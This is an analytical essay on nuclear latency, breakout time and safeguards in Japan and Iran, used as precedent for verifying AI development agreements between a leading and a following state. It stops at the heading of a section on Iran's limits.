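# Nuclear Latency and Threshold States as Precedents for AI Agreements Between Unequal Parties

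## What nuclear latency and breakout time mean, and why AI agreements raise the same question

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, measured by the technology and materials it already has. Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Brazil and Argentina all have some latency, and Japan has a great deal. Depending on the case, other governments have tolerated this capacity under inspection, limited it by agreement, proposed sharing it so that fewer states would want their own, or attacked it from the air, as in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

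People who design agreements on advanced AI study this history because their agreements would have a similar weakness. Two parties can sign the same limits even though one could abandon them and reach the forbidden capability much sooner than the other. Nuclear diplomats have long faced the question of whether the slower party should sign anyway, and on what terms.

### Why a lawful fuel industry comes close to a weapon

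A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Obtaining either is usually the hardest part of a weapons programme, and the civil power industry also uses the processes that produce them.

Enrichment removes uranium-238 to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors rely on for their chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, most power reactors burn fuel at 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use material at around 90 per cent. The step from fuel to weapons material is shorter than these percentages make it look. Natural uranium has roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent the number is 24, and at 90 per cent it is a small fraction of one. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed more than four-fifths of the uranium-238 that a weapons programme would have to remove.

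Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Uranium-fuelled reactors make plutonium as they run, and a few countries recover it to mix into new fuel or to reduce the volume of their waste. Separated plutonium lacks the intense radioactivity that makes spent fuel hard to steal or handle.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, measures such material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the amount at which the possibility of making one weapon cannot be ruled out, set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Civil fuel plants handle tonnes of material.

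### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, prohibits most states from having nuclear weapons but places few limits on the capacity to build them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article III obliges these states to accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as a state keeps its promise not to arm. Governments still disagree on whether that right extends to enrichment and reprocessing, which the article does not name. But the treaty does not limit centrifuges or plutonium stocks, so a state can go a long way towards a weapon without breaking its terms. Article X also lets a party leave on three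 months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Ordinary safeguards rely on what a state declares. The state must report all its nuclear material, and inspectors audit its records, measure samples, put seals and cameras on stored material, and visit the declared plants. These checks can miss what a state does not declare, as they did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large undeclared enrichment effort there, some of it at a site that the IAEA had been visiting for years.

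The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, was the response. A state that adopts it must also report activities such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants at short notice and take environmental samples there. Ordinary safeguards let inspectors check that declared material is where it should be, and the protocol also lets them judge whether the declaration was complete. Adoption is voluntary, and neither the protocol nor ordinary safeguards limit how much capacity a state may build.

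### Terms for states near the line

A threshold state has high nuclear latency and could build nuclear weapons soon after deciding to. Japan is the standard example because it has an advanced industry and holds separated plutonium under inspection.

Hedging is a deliberate policy of keeping the option to arm within reach without taking it, whereas latency implies nothing about intentions. Many analysts read Iran's decision in 2021 to enrich uranium to 60 per cent as hedging, since ordinary power reactors have no use for uranium at that level and Iran's leaders denied wanting a bomb. In 2015 John Carlson, a counsellor to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed signs that separate hedging from honest civil use, including producing or storing more material than reactors could need, poor cooperation with the IAEA, and heavy military involvement in a supposedly civilian programme. These signs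 are evidence of hedging but not proof, since prestige or bad planning can also leave a country with more centrifuges than it needs.

Recessed deterrence goes a step beyond hedging. A state with no deployed weapons deters an enemy through its known ability to assemble or build them, as India and Pakistan did in the years before their 1998 nuclear tests.

Breakout is an open or quickly visible dash for a weapon using declared facilities. North Korea did this in the winter of 2002–03, when it expelled inspectors, announced that it was leaving the treaty and began to reprocess spent fuel that the IAEA had kept under seal. Sneakout means reaching the forbidden capability through hidden sites, as Iraq was trying to do before 1991.

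Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decides to arm, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. Making a usable weapon takes longer. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress that Iran could produce the material for a weapon in less than two weeks but would need several more months to make the weapon itself. Analysts mostly count the shorter period because inspectors can monitor enrichment plants, whereas the later work can be done in small, undeclared buildings. As a result, public debate often mistakes a breakout time of two weeks for the time needed to build a bomb.

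### The timing test

Detection time runs from the start of a violation to its discovery by the other parties. Response time is what those parties then need to take a step that still matters, whether that is sanctions, an attack or a programme of their own. The basic test of an agreement is that

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Suppose Party A could break out in 3 months and Party B in 18. Inspectors need 2 months to discover a violation by either party, and the other governments need 4 more to agree on a response and put it into effect. If B cheats, the response takes effect in month 6, 12 months before B could finish. If A cheats, it finishes in month 3, one month after discovery and three months before the response. The same rules and inspectors therefore protect only A. Better inspection alone would not fix this, because even if discovery were instant, the response would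 take 4 months and A's breakout only 3. B needs either a response prepared well enough to take effect less than a month after discovery, or a physical change that extends A's breakout time beyond 6 months.

The imbalance is worse if each side plans to respond to cheating by building its own weapon. A could have a weapon 5 months after B started cheating, well before B finished, but B would not have one until 20 months after A started. The party with the short breakout time can respond by arming itself, while the slower party depends on allies, sanctions or force.

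*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), offers a version of this test for AI. It builds on an American verification assessment for START, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic arms. That assessment separated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan considers a leader (the party with the most capable AI systems) and a follower (the party behind it) that both pause development. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader is exposed for the time it takes to detect the violation and restart its own development, or until the pause was due to end, if that comes sooner. The leader keeps its lead only if this exposure is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. The response window is the number of months left for acting on a violation.

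The date on which real inspectors find a violation is uncertain, and Gan's treatment of this chance changes what passing the test means. In his illustrative example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Monitoring with only a 32 per cent chance of exposing cheating within those 12 months is enough to deter it, even though such monitoring would take 31 months on average to detect a violation. This is because the follower gains so much from the agreement that a one-in-three risk of losing it outweighs what successful cheating would bring. If the follower cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time.

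A government that wants assurance that it could stop a breakout, and not only to deter a rational opponent from trying, needs far more monitoring. On Gan's formula, holding the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent would take about six times as much. Neither of his two parties would accept that much, and the most that either would accept still leaves a secret breakout with roughly an even chance of success. Gan acknowledges that the payoffs behind these figures are invented, so the percentages can't be used as forecasts. With other payoffs, though, being able to stop a violation would still take more monitoring than deterring one.

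### AI breakout time

AI breakout time is the time a party would need, after deciding to break an AI agreement, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. To use this definition, one has to specify the capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty to prevent the creation of an AI system that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty's coalition would also restrict research that would bring such a system closer. Its members would respond to a violation first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting the work. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Breakout from Plan A would mean training AI past that level.

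The leader and the follower may also have different breakout targets. In Gan's model, the follower's target is the leader's frozen position, while the leader's is a decisive advantage, which Gan assumes takes 12 months to gain. The follower's target is debatable, because overtaking the leader does not guarantee winning the race. In Gan's baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is then a disaster only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to coerce the leader.

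Four inputs set the time: compute, existing models, algorithms and staff.

Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. It is the closest thing AI has to fissile material, because large amounts are hard to assemble and fairly hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), concentrates on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed. They would also have to confirm that nobody had a hidden data centre or a scattered stock of chips, which is the same problem as sneakout.

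A party that lacks a large data centre must build one first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, and the fastest buildout of any frontier data centre so far took about 4. The same paper considers requiring 4 months' notice before withdrawal, so that the remaining members have time to stay ahead of the departing party. That is a month more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, but short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. Notice helps only against a party that leaves openly, and a party whose data centres are already running would not be delayed by construction.

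Existing models matter because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research at the level of top human experts runs ten times as fast as research with a model that can only automate machine-learning engineering. If this is even roughly right, parties that pause at a high level of capability will have shorter breakout times than parties that pause at a low one.

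Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability, and a follower gets many of them from the leader, through publication, imitation or theft. This has an odd consequence for an agreement. Let *G* be the capability gap when the leader halts, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month. The follower then catches up after

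*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*).

The expression *δG*/*a* is the ratio of the follower's borrowed progress to the progress it makes itself. Borrowing shrinks as the gap closes, because a halted leader produces nothing new to copy, so the follower increasingly depends on its own work. A follower six months behind that gets about 80 per cent of its progress from borrowing would need 12 months to catch up, while one that advances almost wholly by its own research would need little more than six. Hardware also affects the time, and in Gan's fuller model a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

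In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that talent or electricity will soon close the gap in AI between China and the United States. At the end of 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as the American lab Anthropic. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions six years later. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it lacks advanced chips and memory, and electricity cannot substitute for them.

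### How far apart the United States and China are

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). This is the most recent published figure, but also one of the least certain, because it is a warning about how wide the gap could become rather than a measurement.

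In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, which it judged the most capable Chinese model up to then. Based on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, CAISI put the general gap between Chinese and American models at about eight months. That is close to the average of seven months since 2023 found by Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index. Over that period, the gap ranged from four to 14 months. For cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

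Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and estimates a smaller average lag of four months since January 2026. Chinese labs have lately made many of the strongest open-weight models, and CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best of them at its release, so the four-month estimate is hard to reconcile with the eight-month one. Part of the difference may come from CAISI's use of two held-out tests, whose questions developers could not have trained on.

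The gap looks smaller still when measured in percentages. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a public test on which it scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. In April, Business Today (2026) reported that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead. A two-point lead on a test where both models score above 80 can still take months to make up. The timing test is measured in months, so it should use the estimates given in months.

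Even an exact figure for the lag would not give either side's breakout time, because the lag measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's present position, when both were racing and the follower was borrowing. Under a pause, the follower might need more time than the lag suggests, or less if it had gained chips. The leader might need very little time to exceed the agreed limit, because its data centres and best models would already be in place. The lag is good evidence that the two breakout times differ, but it does not reliably show by how much. There is also no accepted figure for how large a difference would be safe. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

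There are five broad responses to this inequality. The first is to tolerate unequal latency as long as inspectors can see it, as governments have done with Japan. The second is to keep every party at least an agreed number of months from the forbidden capability. American officials used this reasoning to defend the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The third, which is more demanding, is to deny individual parties the dangerous capability altogether, or to pool it in a facility they run jointly. The fourth is to accept latency as a form of deterrence, on the grounds that a rival has less reason to acquire the forbidden capability if it knows you can do the same. The fifth is to reject the nuclear analogy, on the grounds that a trained model is a file its owner can copy and move, with no equivalent of the "significant quantity" of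 nuclear material that inspectors can weigh.

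## The view that unequal latency can be tolerated under inspection: Japan

Japan is a threshold state with almost ten tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, and other governments have let it keep both the plutonium and the industry behind it. Advocates of tolerance argue from this case that a short breakout time threatens others only if the party that has it might want to arm. If inspectors can confirm what a party owns, and arming would plainly leave it worse off, its neighbours can tolerate the capacity. They may even be safer than if they tried to remove it, because a government that keeps its industry has a reason to let inspectors in, while one told to dismantle it has a reason to hide things.

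Inspection alone would not be enough. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that a state with everything else ready could turn separated plutonium into weapon components in one to three weeks, and it aims to detect the diversion of such material within a month. Discovery could therefore come too late for any response. A deliverable weapon would take Japan much longer. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei reported an internal government estimate that a prototype warhead would take three to five years. But some of that work needs no plutonium and could start before any diversion, so outsiders can't count on having the full three to five years to respond. On the material alone, Japan fails the timing test, so tolerance has to rest largely on its reasons for not arming.

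### The plutonium stock and the plants

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office. Only 9.9 tonnes of this was in Japan. Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8 tonnes, which their plants had separated from spent fuel under contracts with Japanese utilities. The domestic stock rose by 1.3 tonnes during the year because a shipment of mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which combines plutonium with uranium, arrived from France for the Takahama power station. Japan neither separated nor burned any plutonium in 2025.

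The domestic plutonium stock alone amounts to about 1,240 significant quantities. About two-thirds of this plutonium is fissile isotopes, compared with more than 90 per cent of weapons-grade plutonium, and some people in Japan's nuclear industry have argued that plutonium of this grade is useless for weapons. The US Department of Energy rejected that argument in 1997, and the IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kg for both grades.

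Japan also enriches uranium at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori. In the late 1990s the plant's capacity reached 1.05 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. All the original centrifuges had stopped by the end of 2010, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), has since been installing newer ones. The first new centrifuges were running by 2013 and provided 75,000 units a year. That is less than one large power reactor needs, but on the usual estimate of 5,000 units per weapon, it equals the work needed to make highly enriched uranium for 15 weapons.

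The larger project at Rokkasho is a reprocessing plant, which has made test runs but has never operated commercially. JNFL began building it in 1993 and had postponed its completion 27 times by 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The official deadline is now the end of March 2027. In May 2026 Aomori's governor said completion "will definitely be delayed" again, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). In July an official from the national energy agency told him the date might slip, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). At the end of that month JNFL was still preparing an amended design application for the nuclear regulator, according to its progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026). Japan's older reprocessing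 plant, at Tokai, is being decommissioned, so the country currently has no working plant that could add to its stock.

### How the United States came to accept reprocessing

The United States came to accept Japanese reprocessing through bargaining, which nearly failed over the plant at Tokai. Most of Japan's reactors ran on American fuel. Under a 1968 agreement, Japan could reprocess that fuel only if both governments determined that safeguards would be effective. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. President Jimmy Carter responded in April 1977 by deferring commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, and he wanted other countries to defer it too. Japan had just finished the Tokai plant, which could reprocess about 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

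Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government replied that Japan had few energy resources of its own and had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty only the year before, on the understanding that members would keep their civil nuclear rights. American negotiators wanted the plant to produce plutonium already mixed with uranium, so that pure plutonium would never leave it. Converting the finished plant would have caused a long delay.

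The two sides compromised in September 1977. Japan could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years by the existing method, while it studied mixing the plutonium with uranium and postponed a facility for converting plutonium into a solid. The facility Japan later built mixed the two before turning them into powder, and the design for Rokkasho does the same. This makes the product a little harder to misuse, because someone would have to separate the plutonium again, but the IAEA still estimates that turning the mixture into weapon components would take only one to three weeks.

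For the next decade Japan needed repeated American approvals, which made long-term planning difficult. The agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced these approvals with advance consent for 30 years. Japan could reprocess American-origin fuel, send it to Britain and France for reprocessing, and use the plutonium at agreed facilities. The United States kept the right to suspend this consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rose significantly. Critics in Congress thought the United States had given up too much control for too long. South Korea, another American ally, did not get the same terms.

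When the agreement's 30-year term ended in July 2018, neither government asked to renegotiate, and it continued automatically. Either side can now end it with six months' notice. That gives Washington more leverage than it had under the fixed term, although withdrawing would also damage the alliance.

Japan had meanwhile adopted its own limits. Since 1991 its policy has been to hold no surplus plutonium, which it now defines as plutonium "without specific purposes". Two weeks after the 2018 continuation, and after American officials had pressed for reductions, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the stock and not let it exceed its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. It also said the government would approve only as much reprocessing as reactors needed for fuel.

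The total has since fallen by about three tonnes, but it may soon rise. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects 43.7 tonnes at the end of fiscal 2026, 43.6 a year later, and as much as 45.0 at the end of fiscal 2028. Plutonium from Rokkasho will take about four years to become fuel and reach a power station. In *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that JNFL plans to separate 3.2 tonnes in fiscal 2030. The utilities expect to burn only 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2026. Unless many more reactors take MOX fuel, Japan will have to run its new plant well below capacity or break the 2018 limit. The limit is a national policy, so breaking it would not violate any agreement.

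### What inspectors can and cannot measure

In nuclear accounting, the operator keeps a running record of how much plutonium should be in the plant and periodically measures how much is there. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", can result from theft, measurement error, or powder and liquid sticking to the equipment. In 2025, according to the Cabinet Office, Japan's reprocessing facilities had 3.2 kg less plutonium than their records showed, and its fuel fabrication facilities had 0.5 kg more. These discrepancies are small relative to the combined stock of 7.7 tonnes, but the plants were idle. Accounting for plutonium is harder when it is moving through a plant as liquid and powder.

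Take a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If its accounting is uncertain by 1 per cent, which is the IAEA's standard expectation for reprocessing, the uncertainty is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg a year.

At 8 kg each, 80 kg is ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not show whether that much material had gone missing.

The 80 kg figure understates the problem, because the 1 per cent is a standard deviation, a typical size for the error. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss from the annual accounts, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard deviation, which is 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

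JNFL's plans imply that Rokkasho would produce about 6.4 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, less than the common round figure of eight. JNFL expects 3.2 tonnes from 400 tonnes of spent fuel in fiscal 2030, and Nuclear Engineering International gives the plant's maximum as 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The same 1 per cent would be 64 kg, or eight significant quantities, at full capacity and 32 kg, or four, in fiscal 2030.

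More frequent stocktakes help. With a monthly balance, the 8-tonne plant would have about 667 kg to account for each time, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, so small monthly differences can still add up to a large one over the year.

Tokai had this problem while operating on a much smaller scale. In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant's measured plutonium output over 25 years was 206 kg less than the spent fuel should have contained. After further study it attributed most of the gap to causes such as radioactive decay and plutonium lost to waste, which left 59 kg unexplained. There was no evidence that anyone had taken it. Still, explaining the gap took decades even though Japan was open and cooperative, and a gap of that size would matter greatly in a state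 under suspicion.

Containment and surveillance give inspectors evidence that does not depend on weighing. Seals show whether someone has opened a container, cameras record movements, and radiation detectors monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave. At Rokkasho, inspectors also checked pipes and tanks against the design during construction, and the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory so that samples do not have to be sent abroad. If the accounts are 10 kg short but the monitors detect no removal at any exit they cover, measurement error becomes the more likely explanation.

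These measures can't reduce the 80 kg, because cameras don't measure plutonium. If the equipment worked, they show that nothing was removed by the routes they cover. They also do little against open breakout, because inspection makes secret diversion risky for Japan but does not lengthen the time between a public decision to arm and having enough plutonium for a first weapon.

### Why Japan decided against weapons

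China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave Japan a strong motive to reconsider. In January 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told American leaders that he thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did, although he knew the Japanese public disagreed. The cabinet's intelligence office later commissioned a secret study from a group of scholars, who reported in two parts, in 1968 and 1970.

The scholars found that Japan could make a few plutonium weapons, but that a force able to deter China or the Soviet Union would also need expensive delivery and guidance systems. Japan's people and industry were concentrated in a few cities, so the country would remain highly vulnerable even if it armed. Arming would also alarm its neighbours and might lose it American support. The scholars concluded that nuclear weapons would leave Japan less secure.

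A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper, however, recommended that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to produce them. This is close to a definition of hedging. The paper was internal, and no cabinet adopted it as policy, but it shows that at least some officials valued Japan's nuclear program for more than electricity.

The civilian case for reprocessing is also weaker than it was. In *Outlook for the Nuclear Fuel Cycle toward the Next Generation*, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission bases that case on Japan's limited energy resources, more efficient use of uranium and a smaller volume of dangerous waste. Rokkasho has delivered little of these benefits, as it has been delayed 27 times and few reactors burn MOX. Sunk costs, and promises to Aomori that it would not become a permanent dump for spent fuel, can explain why the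 project survives even if Japan has no wish for weapons, but the option to arm may also have helped to keep it going.

### Chinese and domestic objections

TASS's *Japan has enough plutonium to make 5.500 nuclear warheads* quotes China's ambassador to Russia, Zhang Hanhui, who wrote in August 2026 that Japan had enough plutonium for about 5,500 warheads and that its becoming a nuclear power "no longer looks like a fantasy". His figure matches Japan's total stock divided by 8 kg per warhead, so it includes the plutonium in Britain and France, which Japan could not use without their cooperation. *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*, from 1news.az, reports that Dai Huaicheng, secretary general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, also accused Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet of wanting to build up Japan's nuclear potential.

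Japan responds to complaints about its latency by pointing to its inspection record. In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of diversion or of undeclared nuclear activity in Japan during 2025, and concluded that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. Japan has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994. China belongs to the same group of nine countries that agreed to report civil plutonium, but the Cabinet Office's table for the end of 2024 lists its figures as "Unreported". That weakens China's standing to complain about secrecy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about capacity, because reporting a stockpile accurately does not make it smaller.

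Some criticism of Japan's transparency comes from inside the country. In *Reference Material*, written for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, Matsukubo objects that the government has given less detail since its data for the end of 2022. It now combines the holdings of JNFL and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, where it used to list each facility separately. The Cabinet Office maintains that it publishes more than the international guidelines require, which does not contradict Matsukubo's objection. A more serious lapse emerged in 2014, when journalists found that Japan had left 640 kg of plutonium out of its voluntary reports to the IAEA. The material was in unused fuel loaded into a reactor that had not restarted, and officials had considered it exempt. Inspectors knew where it was, but the public figures that outsiders relied on omitted 80 significant quantities.

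Japan's political restraint has also become less certain. Since 1967 its governments have stated that Japan will not produce nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them into the country. In December 2025 a senior official who advises Takaichi on security said he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons. The following July, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi called them a topic that Japan "cannot avoid", while the government was considering whether to revise the three non-nuclear principles. Johnson (2026), in *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*, also cites an April poll by the newspaper Asahi in which 75 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the principles and 21 per cent wanted to revise them. Koizumi's remarks caused concern in Russia as well as China, according to Kommersant's *Япония позволила себе табуированную лексику* (2026).

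Revising the three non-nuclear principles would not necessarily bring Japan closer to building its own bomb. Before taking office, Takaichi questioned the third principle, which bans bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, because it is hard to reconcile with dependence on American ones. Relaxing only that principle could make the American guarantee more credible and a Japanese weapon less necessary. China would still object, and other Japanese politicians might find it easier to question the other two principles.

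### Which conditions carry the case

Japan has had an American guarantee, a public opposed to nuclear weapons, intrusive inspection and a great deal to lose, all at the same time. One country's record cannot show which of these was necessary, but the history suggests roughly how much each mattered.

The alliance with the United States probably matters most. Satō became interested in nuclear weapons because Japan's security had changed, and he accepted American protection instead. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s as the United States was withdrawing troops, which suggests that a guarantee restrains an ally only while the ally believes in it. The guarantee also gives the United States leverage, because if Japan built nuclear weapons it would risk losing both its main defence and American nuclear cooperation.

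Public opposition makes a secret programme harder to staff and an open one harder to get through parliament. The legal barriers are weaker than they may look. The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes, but parliament can amend it, and governments since the 1950s have held that the constitution does not strictly forbid nuclear weapons for minimal self-defence. The Three Non-Nuclear Principles are policy rather than law. The Asahi poll is good evidence that most voters still support them, but not that their support would survive a collapse of the alliance with the United States.

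If Japan were caught building nuclear weapons, it could lose its reactor fuel, because it imports uranium under agreements that restrict the uranium to peaceful use. That threat was larger before the Fukushima accident of 2011, when nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity, than in recent years, when it has supplied about a tenth. Japan still depends on imported oil, gas and food, and on export markets, so broad sanctions would hurt it badly whatever happened to its reactors.

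The other three conditions give Japan reasons not to arm. Transparency adds little to those reasons, but it lets other governments check that Japan is acting consistently with them. Without inspection, China's suspicions would be much harder to answer, and even Japan's allies would have to guess what it was doing. But inspection alone would have left these governments watching a state that could arm before they could stop it.

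The location of the plutonium also helps, because more than three-quarters of it is in Britain and France, out of Japan's immediate reach. But the plutonium in Japan is ample for a breakout, so storage abroad limits the size of a possible arsenal much more than it delays the first weapon.

### How an AI leader or follower would compare

Neither the United States nor China could meet the alliance condition in an AI agreement between them. Japan can do without nuclear weapons partly because a stronger state promises to defend it with its own. No stronger state could protect the AI leader, and China as the follower would probably not accept American protection against an American breakout. Smaller followers such as Britain or Japan could more easily agree to stay behind in return for access to American systems and a promise of defence against hostile ones, if they trusted the promise.

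Domestic opposition would also be a weak restraint on both main parties. Some of their citizens want AI development to slow down, but neither country has an aversion to AI comparable to Japan's aversion to nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Such a norm might form under a long agreement, but the agreement could not rely on it at the start.

Transparency is more achievable, since both parties could declare their data centres and admit inspectors. Chips are separate items, so they are easier to count than plutonium in a tank, but an error of one per cent in a count of a million could still leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for, enough for the large-scale uses that concern Baker and colleagues. Even perfect inspection would not lengthen the leader's breakout time.

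The threat of losing foreign chips if caught could restrain a follower that depended on them. But American export controls already deny China some of those chips, and a penalty already in force adds no deterrence unless the agreement first lifts it. The leader also depends on foreign suppliers, including for chips made in Taiwan and the Dutch machines used to make them, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments rely on American protection and might hesitate to cut off its supply. A successful AI breakout might even weaken the penalties for it. Japan would still need imported oil after testing a nuclear weapon, whereas a leader that gained a decisive advantage in AI might be able to coerce the countries trying to punish it.

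## The view that an agreement should guarantee a minimum breakout time

Other governments did not trust Iran as they trusted Japan, so they tried to lengthen Iran's breakout time. Under the JCPOA, agreed in 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran kept a working enrichment industry but made it much smaller. American officials calculated that Iran would then need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one weapon. Supporters of this approach accept that they can't remove a country's know-how or be sure of its intentions. They want enough warning to act if it decides to arm, and will let it keep any capacity consistent with that.

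### Where the one-year standard came from

*Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* treats breakout time as a creation of the negotiations. Once the Obama administration had moved from refusing any Iranian enrichment to allowing some eventually, negotiators had to decide how much, and a breakout time in months gave them a way to do so. It was also easy to explain to a sceptical Congress. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical article from an American think tank, expected it to be the "big selling point" there.

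*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year figure to January 2014. Gary Samore, until recently President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, told an interviewer that the White House would probably accept a year's notice, because that was "more than enough time to destroy the facility". The administration had not yet settled on a year. In April, Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that he would try for more than a year but might accept six to 12 months, according to *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (Common Dreams, 2014). By October, Kerry was calling a year the minimum.

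The public explanation for choosing 12 months over nine or 15 was thin. When a reporter asked about it in March 2015, a senior American official first said the decision was so old that he or she would have to check, then described a classified model that American laboratories had validated. The United States had not shared the details with its negotiating partners, who had models of their own, according to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), an opinion column hostile to the talks. A centrifuge model can show which limits would keep Iran a year from a weapon's worth of material, but not whether a year is long enough, which depends on how quickly inspectors, diplomats and air forces can act.

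Officials assumed that a year would give them time to detect a violation, impose sanctions and, if sanctions failed, attack. Chin and Lincy argue that only the attack could work that quickly. They cite the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who thought that no financial sanctions would dissuade a leadership that had decided to break out openly. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, former CIA director Michael Hayden and two co-authors doubted that a year was enough, because American agencies would first have to validate the evidence. Their objection is strongest for small or ambiguous violations. If a state broke out openly at a plant that inspectors visited every day, there would be little to validate, and most of the year would remain for the response.

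The year covered only the production of material for one weapon, the stage that inspectors can best monitor. Kerry used this definition in *Secretary Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Lausanne, Switzerland*, when he announced the outline of the deal in April 2015. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that former American officials expected it to take about another year to turn the material into a weapon. It also cites a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that Iran was six months from having enough material for a bomb but about two years from having the bomb itself.

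The standard was therefore cautious, especially since one untested weapon would be of little use to Iran, and several would require several times the material. But the Arms Control Association also warns that if governments believe they must stop a state before it has material for one weapon, they may conclude that they have to bomb it while there is still time for diplomacy.

### What Iran agreed to limit

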